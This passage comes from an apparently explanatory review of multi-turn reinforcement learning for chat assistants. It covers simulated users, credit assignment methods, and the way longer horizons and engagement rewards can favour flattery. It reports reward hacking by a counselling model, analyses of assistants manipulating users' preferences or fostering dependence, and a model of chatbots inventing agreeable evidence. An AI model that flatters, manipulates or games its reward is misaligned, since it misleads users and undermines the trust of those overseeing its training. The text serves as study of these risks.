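1. The assistant writes a possible reply.
2. GPT-4o mini plays the user and continues the conversation with the assistant for a limited number of turns. The simulated user has a goal that the assistant cannot see, and instructions to make vague requests at first.
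3. The system scores the resulting conversation.
4. It repeats the simulation three times and averages the scores.

The average is the reply's multiturn-aware reward:

reward = average over simulated continuations of (goal score − length penalty + interactivity score)

The goal score measures success at the task, for instance whether the finished code passes its tests. The length penalty is λ times the number of tokens, up to a maximum of 1. For coding and mathematics, λ was 0.0005, so the penalty was 0.5 at 1,000 tokens and reached its maximum at 2,000. The interactivity score is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the assistant engages the user.

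This is the arrangement described earlier, in which a learner with γ = 0 receives a reward that includes a forecast of later results. Here the forecast's accuracy is limited by how closely the simulated user matches real users.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the reward with a request for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied code straight away but assumed that the user wanted everything in lower case and common words removed. The other asked about the user's preferences first, and the code that followed passed every test.

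| How the system scored the two replies | Reply it favoured |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness, as a language model judged it on reading | Immediate code |
| Goal score only, no look-ahead | Neither, since both scored 0 |
| Goal, length and interactivity, no look-ahead | The question, slightly |
| Goal, length and interactivity, with look-ahead | The question, by a wide margin |

They trained Llama 3.1 8B on three tasks: editing a document towards an article the simulated user had in mind, writing code, and solving hard mathematics problems. They compared the trained model with the original, both with and without instructions to ask questions and be proactive. The figures below, all out of 100, are for the version trained with DPO on conversations it generated during training.

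| Task and measure | Original model | Told to be proactive | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: pass rate | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Documents: interactivity | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Code: interactivity | 22 | 34 | 52 |
| Mathematics: interactivity | 44 | 46 | 60 |

Wu and colleagues summarise these results as an average relative gain of 18.5% in task success and 46.3% in interactivity over the better of the two baselines. In absolute terms, success rose by 2 to 4 points, which on the mathematics task means about eight more correct answers out of 200. The trained model also used fewer tokens than either baseline on every task.

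### Looking ahead or asking more questions?

The largest gains were in interactivity, which was also part of the reward. The judge's instructions reserved the top score for an assistant that was very engaging and asked all the relevant questions. A model could learn to ask more questions from this part of the reward alone, without any look-ahead.

To separate the two effects, Wu and colleagues trained models for the document task with the same three reward terms but different amounts of look-ahead. The models trained with one, two or three simulated turns produced documents closer to the target, used fewer tokens and were more interactive than the model trained with none. More look-ahead generally helped, and the researchers chose two turns to balance the benefit against the extra computing it required. This is the best evidence in the paper that look-ahead itself matters, but it comes from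 only one task. The comparison also didn't include a model trained with look-ahead but without the interactivity score, so it can't show how much look-ahead would increase question-asking in a model rewarded only for success and brevity.

The trained model sometimes asked for clarification unnecessarily. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%.

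### Do the gains reach real people?

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Each person exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant and rated the interaction every three turns and at the end. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. Ratings of the original model fell as the conversation went on, while ratings of CollabLLM rose. Some people complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

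This shows that the full method worked better than the original model, but the study had no group using a model trained on the same rewards without look-ahead. People also rated their own documents as soon as they finished, so the ratings covered a whole conversation but came before anyone else had read the blog post or personal statement.

A later experiment with the same three kinds of writing was less encouraging. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, on a single reward at the end of each simulated conversation. They varied only the simulated user, using two versions. One was a language model instructed to act like a user, which is the usual choice and the one Wu and colleagues made. The other was a model trained further on messages real users sent to chatbots. Then 283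 people compared the resulting assistants side by side.

| Simulated user in training | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the realistic user | Real people's preference over the original assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Role-playing model | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Model trained on real users' messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that user by 20 points, but real people liked it no better than the original. Suh and colleagues attribute this to role-players being unusually cooperative and clear. Real users are vaguer, skip steps and get frustrated, so the assistant had practised on conversations it would rarely have with them. Using a larger role-playing model did not help. In another comparison, multi-turn training did not by itself beat single-turn training on recorded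 conversations. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also reports the best average results with simulators that its researchers had trained for the purpose, although its reward was the average of the ratings for each turn rather than a single rating of the whole conversation.

The two studies with people may have reached different results partly because they collected opinions differently. Wu and colleagues' participants rated stretches of conversation, while Suh and colleagues' participants chose the better reply at every turn and might have rejected a question whose benefit only appeared two messages later. Choosing at every turn could understate the benefit of any training that gives up immediate approval for a better result.

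### What multi-turn training improves

If rewarding whole conversations teaches a model to think ahead, its early decisions should improve. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that play a grid game, write code, query databases and use software tools. The main training method gave one reward at the end of each attempt. The researchers then put the models from before and after training in identical situations and compared their next actions.

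In the grid game, FrozenLake, they could calculate exactly how good each move was for the rest of the game, discounting later rewards at γ = 0.95. In the coding task, they ran the code from each step and counted the tests it passed.

| Measure | FrozenLake | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Situations where the trained model acted better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| The same, just after a mistake | 65.7% | 67.3% |
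| Success after a mistake, before training | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success after a mistake, after training | 51.3% | 38.5% |

The trained model's single decisions were slightly worse on average. Its advantage appeared after mistakes and late in an attempt. The FrozenLake result bears most directly on short-sightedness, because that measure would have given full credit to a move that helped only later. The coding measure could miss a delayed benefit, because a step that gathers useful information may pass no tests.

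Relying on later repairs hurts performance when there are few turns in which to make them. With the full number of turns and eight attempts at each coding problem, training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 48% to 59%. With a quarter of the turns, training lowered it from 34% to 29%. During training on the coding task, the average quality of single steps declined even as overall success rose. Zhu and colleagues reduced the problem by varying the turn limit during training and telling the model how many turns it had left. Success was then 38% with a quarter of the turns and 61% with all of them. In FrozenLake, rewarding each move by its exact long-run value also helped, but such values are rarely available in real tasks.

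REFUEL's results follow a similar pattern, with gains in later replies and none in the first. CollabLLM is an exception, since asking questions before writing code is a better early decision. This might be because CollabLLM estimated the later effects of each reply separately, while the agents' main training method spread one final reward over everything they had done. But the tasks also differ, and none of the agents had a user to please, so the comparison can only suggest what would happen to an assistant that gives advice. If the pattern carries over, someone who asks one question and acts on the answer would gain little from an assistant that has mainly learned to correct itself later.

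### Does it reduce sycophancy?

These experiments measured correct answers, task success, interactivity, satisfaction, or which conversation a judge preferred, but none measured sycophancy. A limited literature search found no study that tested the same model for sycophancy before and after multi-turn training, though one may exist. The closest measurements come from Yang and colleagues, who followed models through the ordinary stages of training.

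CollabLLM hints that rewarding whole conversations might make an assistant less passive. A participant who used the original model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and Wu and colleagues contrast this with the questions and suggestions of their trained model. But an assistant can ask users what they want without telling them when they are wrong, and CollabLLM's goal score takes the user's goal as given. If a user wanted help with a letter resigning from her job before her new contract had arrived, an assistant could ask good questions about tone, write the letter she had in mind and get the top score without mentioning the risk.

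Training over several turns does not correct a faulty reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling model using a reward model that had learned from psychologists' preferences. When they trained it one reply at a time, its reward kept rising, but its score on an independent test of counselling conversations peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. By then, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay". The model still exploited the reward model when they trained it over several turns with a simulated user. That reward averaged the scores of individual replies, so the result does not rule out a benefit from judging the conversation as a whole. Penalising habits that another language model identified during training worked better.

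A before-and-after test would have to cover whole conversations. In *FIGS* (2026), a five-turn test, users apply pressure, flatter the assistant and disclose more about themselves as the conversation goes on. Only 6% of sycophantic failures came in the assistant's first reply, while between 57% and 63% came in the last two. Some may have begun sooner, because the judge recorded the clearest failure rather than the earliest, but a test that stops after one reply would miss most of them.

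## How can one late reward be divided among many replies?

A score for a whole conversation does not show which replies earned it. TAMER could attribute a late button press to something the agent had done less than half a second earlier. A conversation-level reward has no such time window, so the training method needs another way to divide the credit.

### Why late rewards are noisy

Chance affects the final score at every turn, because users mention different things and read the same sentence differently. If each of T replies contributes independent noise with the same variance, the variances add, so the final score has T times the noise variance of a single reply.

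To find out whether one version of a reply works better than another, a researcher could compare two groups of conversations that differ only in that reply. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × T / d²

conversations, where d is the size of the difference, measured in standard deviations of one reply's noise. If d is 0.2, each group needs about 390 conversations when there is one reply and 3,900 when there are ten.

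Each conversation carries some information about all ten replies, so training does not need 3,900 new conversations for each one. But the noise may be worse than the formula assumes, because an early misunderstanding can affect everything that follows. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, cites a setup in which programming agents took about 64 turns per task. At that length, the formula gives about 25,000 attempts per group.

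### Giving every reply the same score

The simplest method ignores the problem. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts from the same starting point, and every reply in an attempt receives

credit = (final score − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of four conversations score 1 and the other two score 0, every reply in the successful conversations gets +1 and every reply in the others gets −1. A bad reply in a successful conversation therefore gets undeserved credit. These errors cancel out in the long run because bad replies appear more often in conversations that fail. The method requires no extra model or assumptions about which replies matter, but it doesn't reduce the noise.

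### Predicting how the conversation will end

A value function is a model that predicts the final score from the conversation so far. Comparing its predictions before and after a reply gives an estimate of the reply's advantage:

advantage = reward now + γ × value after the reply − value before it

Suppose the value function predicts 0.5 at the start, 0.7 after the first reply and 0.4 after the second, and the conversation ends after the third with a score of 1. With γ = 1, the three replies get +0.2, −0.3 and +0.6. These add up to 0.5, the amount by which the final score exceeded the original prediction. If the predictions are accurate, the first reply's credit contains none of the noise from later replies, so the ten-reply problem becomes more like the one-reply problem.

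The predictions may be wrong, so most systems mix them with what actually happened. Generalized advantage estimation adds later differences to a reply's credit, multiplying each by one more factor of γλ than the one before, where λ is between 0 and 1. In the example, the first reply gets 0.2 at λ = 0, which relies entirely on the predictions, 0.42 at λ = 0.9, and 0.5 at λ = 1, which uses the final score.

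A value function is another large network to train and keep in memory. Many systems also recalculate the advantage at every token, although the user sees nothing until the reply is complete. *CAPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates one advantage for each complete action, and reports better results than other common methods in question answering, literature search and text-based tasks. *MICA* (2026), a method for long emotional-support conversations, doesn't use a value function because the function's errors can build up over many turns.

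### Trying a different reply from the same point

A more direct method is to return to the moment before a reply, try an alternative and see how each version ends:

credit = average final score with this reply − average final score with the alternative

Zhang proves that this comparison gives an unbiased estimate of the difference the reply made, provided that both versions start from the same state and continue under the same rules. REFUEL and CollabLLM both simulate continuations in a similar way. The comparison is impossible with a real user, who would still remember the first reply when judging the second.

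The number of replies that must be generated rises quickly, even with simulated users. Continuing a ten-reply conversation to its end three times after each reply takes 135 extra replies. Comparing two options at every turn of every branch would take 1,024 conversations, and *MICA* cites this exponential growth as a reason to avoid such comparisons. REFUEL limits the computation by branching at only one randomly chosen turn.

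Zhang shows that developers can't always get the same information from transcripts they already have, or even tell from them whether a piece of advice helped or hurt. In an example adapted from the proof, a telephone adviser tells confident callers to confront their boss and hesitant callers to wait. The transcripts don't record tone of voice, and things go well for everyone. It may be that confronting the boss would have worked for all the callers, while waiting would not have worked for the confident ones. It may also be that everyone would have done well by waiting, and confrontation would have gone badly for the hesitant callers. The better general advice is confrontation in the first case and waiting in the second, but the transcripts are identical.

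An assistant that reads only text and chooses between two replies at random avoids this problem, since its choice can't depend on anything hidden. But comparing the two replies would require many users to reach the same point in the same conversation, and long conversations almost never repeat.

### Redistributing the final score

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, turned credit assignment into a prediction problem. They trained a network on completed episodes to predict the final return, and had it update its prediction after every step. Each action then receives

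new reward = prediction after this action − prediction after the previous one

If a prediction jumps from 0.4 to 0.8 after the assistant asks when the new contract starts, the question gets the 0.4 increase as its reward immediately rather than at the end of the conversation.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that redistributing rewards this way does not change which behaviour is best, as long as the new rewards in each episode add up to the original return. In the ideal case, the expected future reward after every action is zero, because each action's full reward arrives immediately. A learner with γ = 0 could then make far-sighted choices. RUDDER learned exponentially faster than several standard methods on artificial tasks with long delays. It also improved scores on Atari video games, most clearly in those with late rewards.

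The method depends on the network identifying the point in the conversation that led to the reward. If a user's last message is "thanks, that solved it", a network can predict the final score from those words and ignore everything before them. The last reply would then get nearly all the credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a version of this the explaining-away problem, in which later events hide the actions that caused the reward. The method can also credit a sign of success as if it were a cause. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes simpler alternatives, including one that divides the return equally among all the actions and so needs no such network.

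### Rewarding a search for the evidence it finds

When the right answer is known during training, there is a cheaper way to measure progress. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained agents to answer difficult questions by searching through documents, with up to 60 tool calls per question. After each call, a frozen copy of the original model calculated how probable the correct answer was, given everything the agent had found so far. The gap is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens plus a small constant, and each call receives

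credit = ln(gap before the call / gap after it)

Cutting the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 earns a credit of 0.69, while cutting it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns only 0.02. The credits add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the first gap to the last, so an agent can't increase the total by making pointless searches.

A search often returns only a list of links, and the agent finds the useful evidence when it opens one of them. Tao and colleagues therefore averaged each call's credit with that of the next two calls, so that the search that led to the document would also be rewarded, although the credits then no longer added up to the exact total. They added this averaged credit to the ordinary GRPO credit for a correct final answer.

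Adding turn-level credit to GRPO raised average accuracy on four search benchmarks from 29.5% to 34.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 32.5% to 38.1% for a 30-billion-parameter model. On one benchmark, the smaller model scored 30.0% without the credit and 35.6% with it. Its score fell to 31.1% when the credit had too much weight and to 28.9% when it looked too many calls ahead. These comparisons used single training runs, but the drops are large enough to suggest that both settings need careful tuning.

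Tao and colleagues say that the method may not suit open-ended assistants, which have no single correct answer to check against. For example, the question of whether to leave a job has no such answer.

### Is it better to concentrate the credit?

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Coverage, Not Targeting* that directing credit to the steps that made a difference can backfire. Their agent handled requests to an online shop, such as exchanging an order. It had to look up the customer, the order and the replacement product before making the change, but only the last step altered the database that the checking program examined.

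Each of five runs used its own batch of attempts to train separate copies of the model, which differed only in how the final score was converted into credit. The partial score rewards each required database change, while the all-or-nothing score rewards only complete success.

| Score used in training | Steps that received credit | Required changes made correctly on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 52.2% |
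| All-or-nothing | Every step | 48.4% |
| Partial | Every step | 56.3% |
| Partial | Steps that changed the database | 51.0% |
| Partial | Random steps | 51.3% |

The last row comes from four of the five runs. Crediting only the steps that visibly made progress worked worse in all five runs than crediting every step. It worked about as badly as crediting steps chosen at random. In 98% of attempts, a single step made all the visible progress, but success required a chain of five to eight steps. The lookups received no credit, although the agent could not have made the exchange without them.

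Crediting every step in full also gives out more credit in total, which might have explained the result. To check this, Zhou and colleagues kept the total fixed and divided it in different ways, using 20 runs with ToolACE, a model from a different family. Putting it all on one step lowered success by 4.8 percentage points compared with dividing it equally among all turns. Putting it on about three steps lowered success by 1.7 points, and spreading it over every tool call made no clear difference.

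In an artificial task, targeting became better only when the checker could verify about 80% of the necessary steps. The shop's checker could verify about 15%, and the checker in a second benchmark about 40%.

TRACE doesn't contradict this, because its turn-level credit adds new information about the probability of the correct answer, whereas Zhou and colleagues only moved existing credit around. Every step in TRACE also keeps its share of the final result. Zhou and colleagues looked at only a single training update, because after that each copy of the model would have collected different data.

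The finding probably carries over to advice in one respect. Users don't thank an assistant for asking whether they have signed a new contract, but the later advice depends on the answer, and a method that credited only the reply the user thanked would give the question no credit. Results are harder to trace to the assistant in career advice than in a shop, where the database shows exactly what changed, because they also depend on employers, friends and luck. Spreading the credit evenly would still reward the early question, but the developer would need many more conversations to average out those other influences.

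A version of the partial score with only three levels kept 96% of the full version's advantage over the all-or-nothing score. Asking users whether advice worked, partly worked or failed might therefore provide most of the benefit of a detailed rating, though the experiment didn't test ratings by people.

### Learning which replies mattered in a conversation

Much of the research on credit assignment concerns mathematics, code and tool use. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a general method in conversation, in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, to tutor in mathematics, help write documents and question patients before diagnosing them, with a larger model playing the users.

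Only the end of each conversation received a score. To divide it, Wang and colleagues trained a second copy of the model to predict that score. For each reply, they added up

β × ln(probability under the trained copy / probability under the original)

over all its tokens, where β is a scaling constant. The copy learns to make these sums large in conversations that end well, so a reply with a large sum is one that the copy associates with success. A softmax then turns the sums into shares of the final score:

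share of reply k = e^(sₖ/η) / (e^(s₁/η) + e^(s₂/η) + …)

Here sₖ is the reply's sum and η sets how concentrated the shares are. With sums of 2, 1 and 0 and η = 1, the shares are 67%, 24% and 9%, so a final score of 0.8 is split into rewards of 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. A very small η gives everything to one reply, and a very large η divides the score equally.

| How training divided the final score | Tutoring: correct answers | Documents: similarity to target | Medical: diagnosis score |
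|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.8 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| Same score for every reply | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Value function | 26.8 | 40.6 | 58.4 |
| Random shares, equal on average | 30.0 | 37.8 | 63.2 |
| Shares chosen by a language model | 28.9 | 42.3 | 66.8 |
| Learned shares | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

Learned shares did best in all three tasks. The value function did worse than the undivided score in two of them, but it used a different training algorithm, so that comparison is less exact. Wang and colleagues report a 34% gain in tutoring over giving every reply the same score, but the measure they used includes a penalty for length. Correct answers rose by 3.4 points, while the model's output shrank from about 1,440 tokens to 620.

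Three experts also chose the best and worst replies in 32 of the conversations. The learned scores matched 48 of their 64 choices, compared with the 16 expected by chance. Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger model, matched 58. The learned scores therefore seem to reflect something people recognise as quality.

However, they can track only what the final score rewards, which in these tasks was a correct answer, a document close to the target or an accurate diagnosis. If the final score were the user's satisfaction at the end of the chat, the same method would identify the replies that had pleased the user most and reward those more precisely than before.

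### Scoring every change in the user's mood

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation. It has 2,222 scenarios in which a model has to comfort someone, repair trust after its own mistake, build rapport, or stay firm under pressure without making the user angrier. A language model plays the user and, after every reply, updates two numbers from 0 to 100, one for how upset the user is and one for the user's relationship with the assistant. The final score depends on how far both numbers have moved towards a realistic good ending or a clear breakdown.

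The same numbers provide a score for each turn:

turn score = ½ × (fall in distress / 100) + ½ × (improvement in relationship / 100)

Adding these scores directly to the final reward would favour conversations with a higher average turn score, on top of the reward for their results. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtracted the conversation's own average:

credit = credit for the final score + α × (turn score − average turn score)

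The added terms sum to zero over the conversation, so they shift credit between replies without changing the total. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with α = 15 and then removed parts of the method one at a time. A positive score means the simulated user ended up better off than at the start.

| Training | All scenarios | Staying firm under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| None | −22.4 | −21.4 |
| Final score only | −4.9 | −16.0 |
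| Turn scores added without subtracting the average | +10.0 | −2.0 |
| Full method | +22.4 | +0.2 |

The full method also raised the overall score from −23.7 to +16.6 when a different language model simulated the user. The improvement was smaller than with the first simulator, mainly in scenarios about comfort and rapport, which suggests that the assistant had partly learned the kind of warmth that the first simulator responded well to. In more than 4,000 pairwise comparisons, people ranked 15 existing models in roughly the same order as the simulators did, but these comparisons did not include the trained models.

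All 15 existing models scored below zero when they had to stay firm. Turn-level credit raised the trained model to about zero, so it did not improve on easier scenarios by getting worse at these. But the score measures only the user's distress and the relationship, with no separate term for whether the assistant kept to its position. A user may calm down because the assistant handled a refusal well or because it gave in.

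Turn scores of this kind can also punish a reply for being unwelcome. For example, three replies might have turn scores of 0, −0.10 and +0.16. The second tells the user something she doesn't want to hear, and the third helps her deal with it. The conversation ends well and earns a credit of +1 for its final score. The average turn score is 0.02, so with α = 15 the replies get +0.7, −0.8 and +3.1. Training makes the honest second reply less likely, even though the good ending may have depended on it.

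### The user's next message as a reward

*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) similarly used the user's next reaction to train customer-service agents. A turn scored +1 if the simulated user then confirmed a proposal, ended the conversation or supplied information the agent had asked for, and −1 if the user asked for clarification, challenged the solution or changed their mind. The method compared this score with those of other attempts at the same point and added it, at no more than half weight, to the credit for completing the task.

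Over three training runs per model, average success in nine groups of tasks rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter model. Much of the gain came from telecom support, which was not part of the reinforcement learning. On one set of retail tasks, the larger model's success fell from 69.0% to 62.3%. In a separate check with the smaller model, randomly swapping good and bad reactions removed the telecom gain, and attaching each reaction to the wrong turn removed the gain across all tasks combined. The reactions therefore carried real information about the turns they followed.

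In customer service, a challenge often means the agent misunderstood the request, but in advice it may mean the assistant told the user she is wrong. The rule would give −1 to a reply advising her to wait for the signed contract if she argued back, and +1 to a reply she accepted at once. Zhao and colleagues say that the reactions do not measure correctness, and they limited their weight to reduce the risk of reward hacking.

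Scoring each turn makes it much easier to learn from a long conversation, but the easiest scores to collect are the user's immediate reactions, which the late reward was supposed to replace. None of these experiments measured sycophancy, so the size of the problem is unknown.

Multiplying each turn's score by the final result, instead of adding the two, is a partial safeguard. *TAMTRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this when training models to take notes on long documents, so no turn earned anything if the final answer was wrong. Under the same rule, a pleasing reply would earn nothing in a conversation that ended badly, but it could still get more than its share of the credit in one that ended well.

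### When turn scores leave the goal unchanged

A result that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999 shows how to add frequent rewards without changing which behaviour is best. The designer chooses a potential, Φ, which gives every state of the conversation a number, and adds

extra reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

This is potential-based reward shaping. If γ = 1 and Φ is the user's mood, a reply that lifts her mood from 0.5 to 0.9 immediately earns an extra reward of 0.4, but later changes are then measured from 0.9. If Φ is set to 0 when the episode ends, the last step subtracts 0.9, and the extra rewards add up to −0.5 whatever the assistant did in between.

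In the earlier example of the user who wants to resign, following the agreeing reply led to a result worth 0.2 to her, and following the correcting reply led to one worth 0.8. Suppose her mood starts at 0.5, and agreement raises it to 0.9 while correction lowers it to 0.2.

| What the reply is credited with | Agreeing reply | Correcting reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later result only | 0.2 | 0.8 | Correction |
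| Later result plus the immediate change in mood | 0.6 | 0.5 | Agreement |
| Later result plus all shaping rewards, with mood set to 0 at the end | −0.3 | 0.3 | Correction |
| The first shaping reward only | 0.4 | −0.3 | Agreement |
| The first shaping reward only, with an accurate forecast as Φ | −0.3 | 0.3 | Correction |

The third row keeps the original difference of 0.6 between the replies. For shaping to preserve such differences in general, Φ must depend only on the state and have the same fixed value at every ending, and the shaping must use the learner's own γ. The learner must also count all the later rewards, including the one that takes the mood bonus back. The fourth row leaves that reward out, so the agreeing reply scores higher again.

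The methods above do not meet all of these conditions. Zhao and colleagues say that their method is not shaping of this kind. EIBench credits each reply with its own effect on the user's state but not with the changes that follow, much as in the fourth row. TRACE's basic credit is a difference between two potentials, but the potential does not return to a fixed value at the end. This matters less when the leftover potential reflects evidence for the correct answer than it would if it reflected the user's good mood.

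Shaping also does not guarantee fast learning. Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that it leaves the original late reward in place, so learning can still be exponentially slow. If the potential were the user's mood, an assistant would quickly learn to please the user and would then have to unlearn that habit from the late, noisy rewards.

In the last row of the table, Φ is an accurate forecast of the later result. It starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.2 after agreement or 0.8 after correction. A learner with γ = 0 then makes the right choice, as with the forecast-based rewards described earlier. An accurate value function or RUDDER's ideal redistribution would provide such a forecast. If the forecast is wrong, only a learner that also counts the later rewards can correct the mistake when the real result arrives.

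## When does a longer horizon make approval-seeking worse?

Suppose a user rates a flattering reply 0.9 and a correcting reply 0.6, and training also counts her rating of the next conversation, discounted by γ. If the assistant flattered her, she rates it 0.9 again. If it corrected her, she likes it a little more than before and rates it 0.7. The total reward is 0.9 + 0.9γ for flattery and 0.6 + 0.7γ for correction, so flattery's advantage is 0.3 + 0.2γ, which grows as γ increases.

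| Discount factor γ | Flattery | Correction | Flattery's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 1.71 | 1.23 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.30 | 0.50 |

Flattery earns the higher return at every discount factor γ, and its advantage grows as γ increases. A longer horizon gives more weight to whatever the later reward measures, which in this case is also approval.

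For correction to earn more total reward than flattery at γ = 0.9, the corrected user's later rating would have to be at least 0.33 higher than the flattered user's. A gap of only 0.05 would be enough if it recurred in every later conversation, without end, and γ were above about 0.86. So a longer horizon helps when later rewards reflect how the advice affected the user, and makes approval-seeking worse when they reflect how much she still likes being agreed with.

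### Changing the user

A longer horizon can also reward an assistant for changing the person who rates it. Suppose someone keeps asking for help with difficult emails. Teaching her to write them herself earns 0.9 once, and then she stops asking. Writing each email for her earns 0.7 every time. At γ = 0, training favours teaching. Above about γ = 0.22, it favours keeping her dependent, and at γ = 0.9 writing her emails earns 7 in total. This incentive exists only if training counts rewards from later conversations, which standard RLHF does not do.

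*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a general model of this problem, in which a person's ratings depend on their current preferences, beliefs and emotions, all of which the AI's actions can change. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one, which gives the system a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one gives a reward of 100. If leaving him alone gives no reward, converting him is worse than leaving him alone over one step, equal over two and better over three or more.

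They also prove a more general result for cases where one action permanently changes a person's state of mind. If the average reward per step can be even slightly higher after the change, every optimal strategy makes the change over a long enough horizon. For instance, 50 replies that each earn an extra 0.1 points make up for a one-off loss of 5 points.

Shortening the horizon removes some of these incentives. A system trained over three steps can't learn a form of persuasion that takes ten, and it has less time to earn back the reward it gives up while persuading someone. But a short horizon can also leave out the harm that influence does later. Clickbait gets more clicks today but makes people trust the recommendations less tomorrow, so a system with a horizon of one step always chooses it, while a system that looks further ahead may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one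 reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

### Which version of the user should judge?

If advice can change what someone wants, developers must decide whether to reward the assistant according to that person's earlier or later judgement. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. For an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health might be easier than continuing to encourage her. She ends up content with her diet and rates the assistant highly, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

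Hindsight feedback doesn't solve this problem, because the user gives it after the advice has changed his preferences. If the reward depends only on his final opinion, training favors changing his preferences even with a horizon of one step. Relying on the user's original preferences can instead entrench them. A therapy chatbot trained to satisfy someone who currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought would encourage those patterns, even if he would later have come to question them.

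Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious permits only behaviour that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as the AI doing nothing, so in Bob's case the AI does nothing. You also can't tell from the rewards alone whether a change is bad, because the same −100 followed by rewards of 100 could describe a student who hates the first piano lesson and loves all the later ones.

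### Training for engagement

In March 2023, the company Chai Research published *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues), an early example of optimising chatbots for continued use. The chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. The researchers trained reward models on what users did after each reply, such as whether they continued the conversation or pressed a button to get a different reply. The chatbot wrote four possible replies to each message, and the reward model chose which one to send.

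A 30-day test compared chatbots with different reward models, each given to a different group of new users, with a chatbot that had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

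In other tests, conversations became up to 70% longer. The reward model that prolonged conversations most was the worst of the three at bringing people back a month later, so even two measures of engagement can favour different replies. Neither measures whether the user was better off. A long conversation may mean someone is enjoying a story, or that they have nobody else to talk to.

The experiment by Irvine and colleagues shows that developers can easily collect a "long-term" reward that measures only use. It did not test a longer training horizon, because the chatbot's parameters stayed fixed and the reward model scored one reply at a time. An assistant that earned such a reward for every further message could gain by never quite solving the problem, much like the agents that circled for praise instead of finishing their task.

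### When the long-term goal belongs to someone else

The later reward may also reflect the interests of the company that runs the assistant. Besides their teaching experiment, Lang and colleagues tested their multi-turn method, MTPO, on a simulated car dealer whose reward was the sale price. They say a per-turn rating would misjudge a reply that asks too high a price, because the reply may look like a mistake on its own but can be part of a strategy that leads to a more expensive sale.

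The task comes from *LMRL Gym* (2023), a set of tests for multi-turn training. In one sample conversation, a buyer says he can't spend more than $70,000 and ends up paying $69,500. That is an excellent result for the dealer, and a longer horizon helps achieve it. A buyer who asked the same assistant for advice would want a low price.

Standard reinforcement learning on the price earned an average reward of 58.4, and MTPO earned 57.1 when it used comparisons based on the price. With a fixed set of preferences instead, MTPO earned 58.6 and multi-turn RLHF earned 53.2. These results show that multi-turn training can train a model to pursue a seller's goal about as readily as a teacher's. They don't show how much looking ahead raised the price, because all of these methods trained on whole conversations.

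### How agreement builds up over a conversation

An assistant doesn't need a long horizon to cause long-term harm. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model a user who starts out unsure whether a claim is true, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. The more strongly she believes something, the more likely she is to say it.
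2. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one reports, or invents, whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated.
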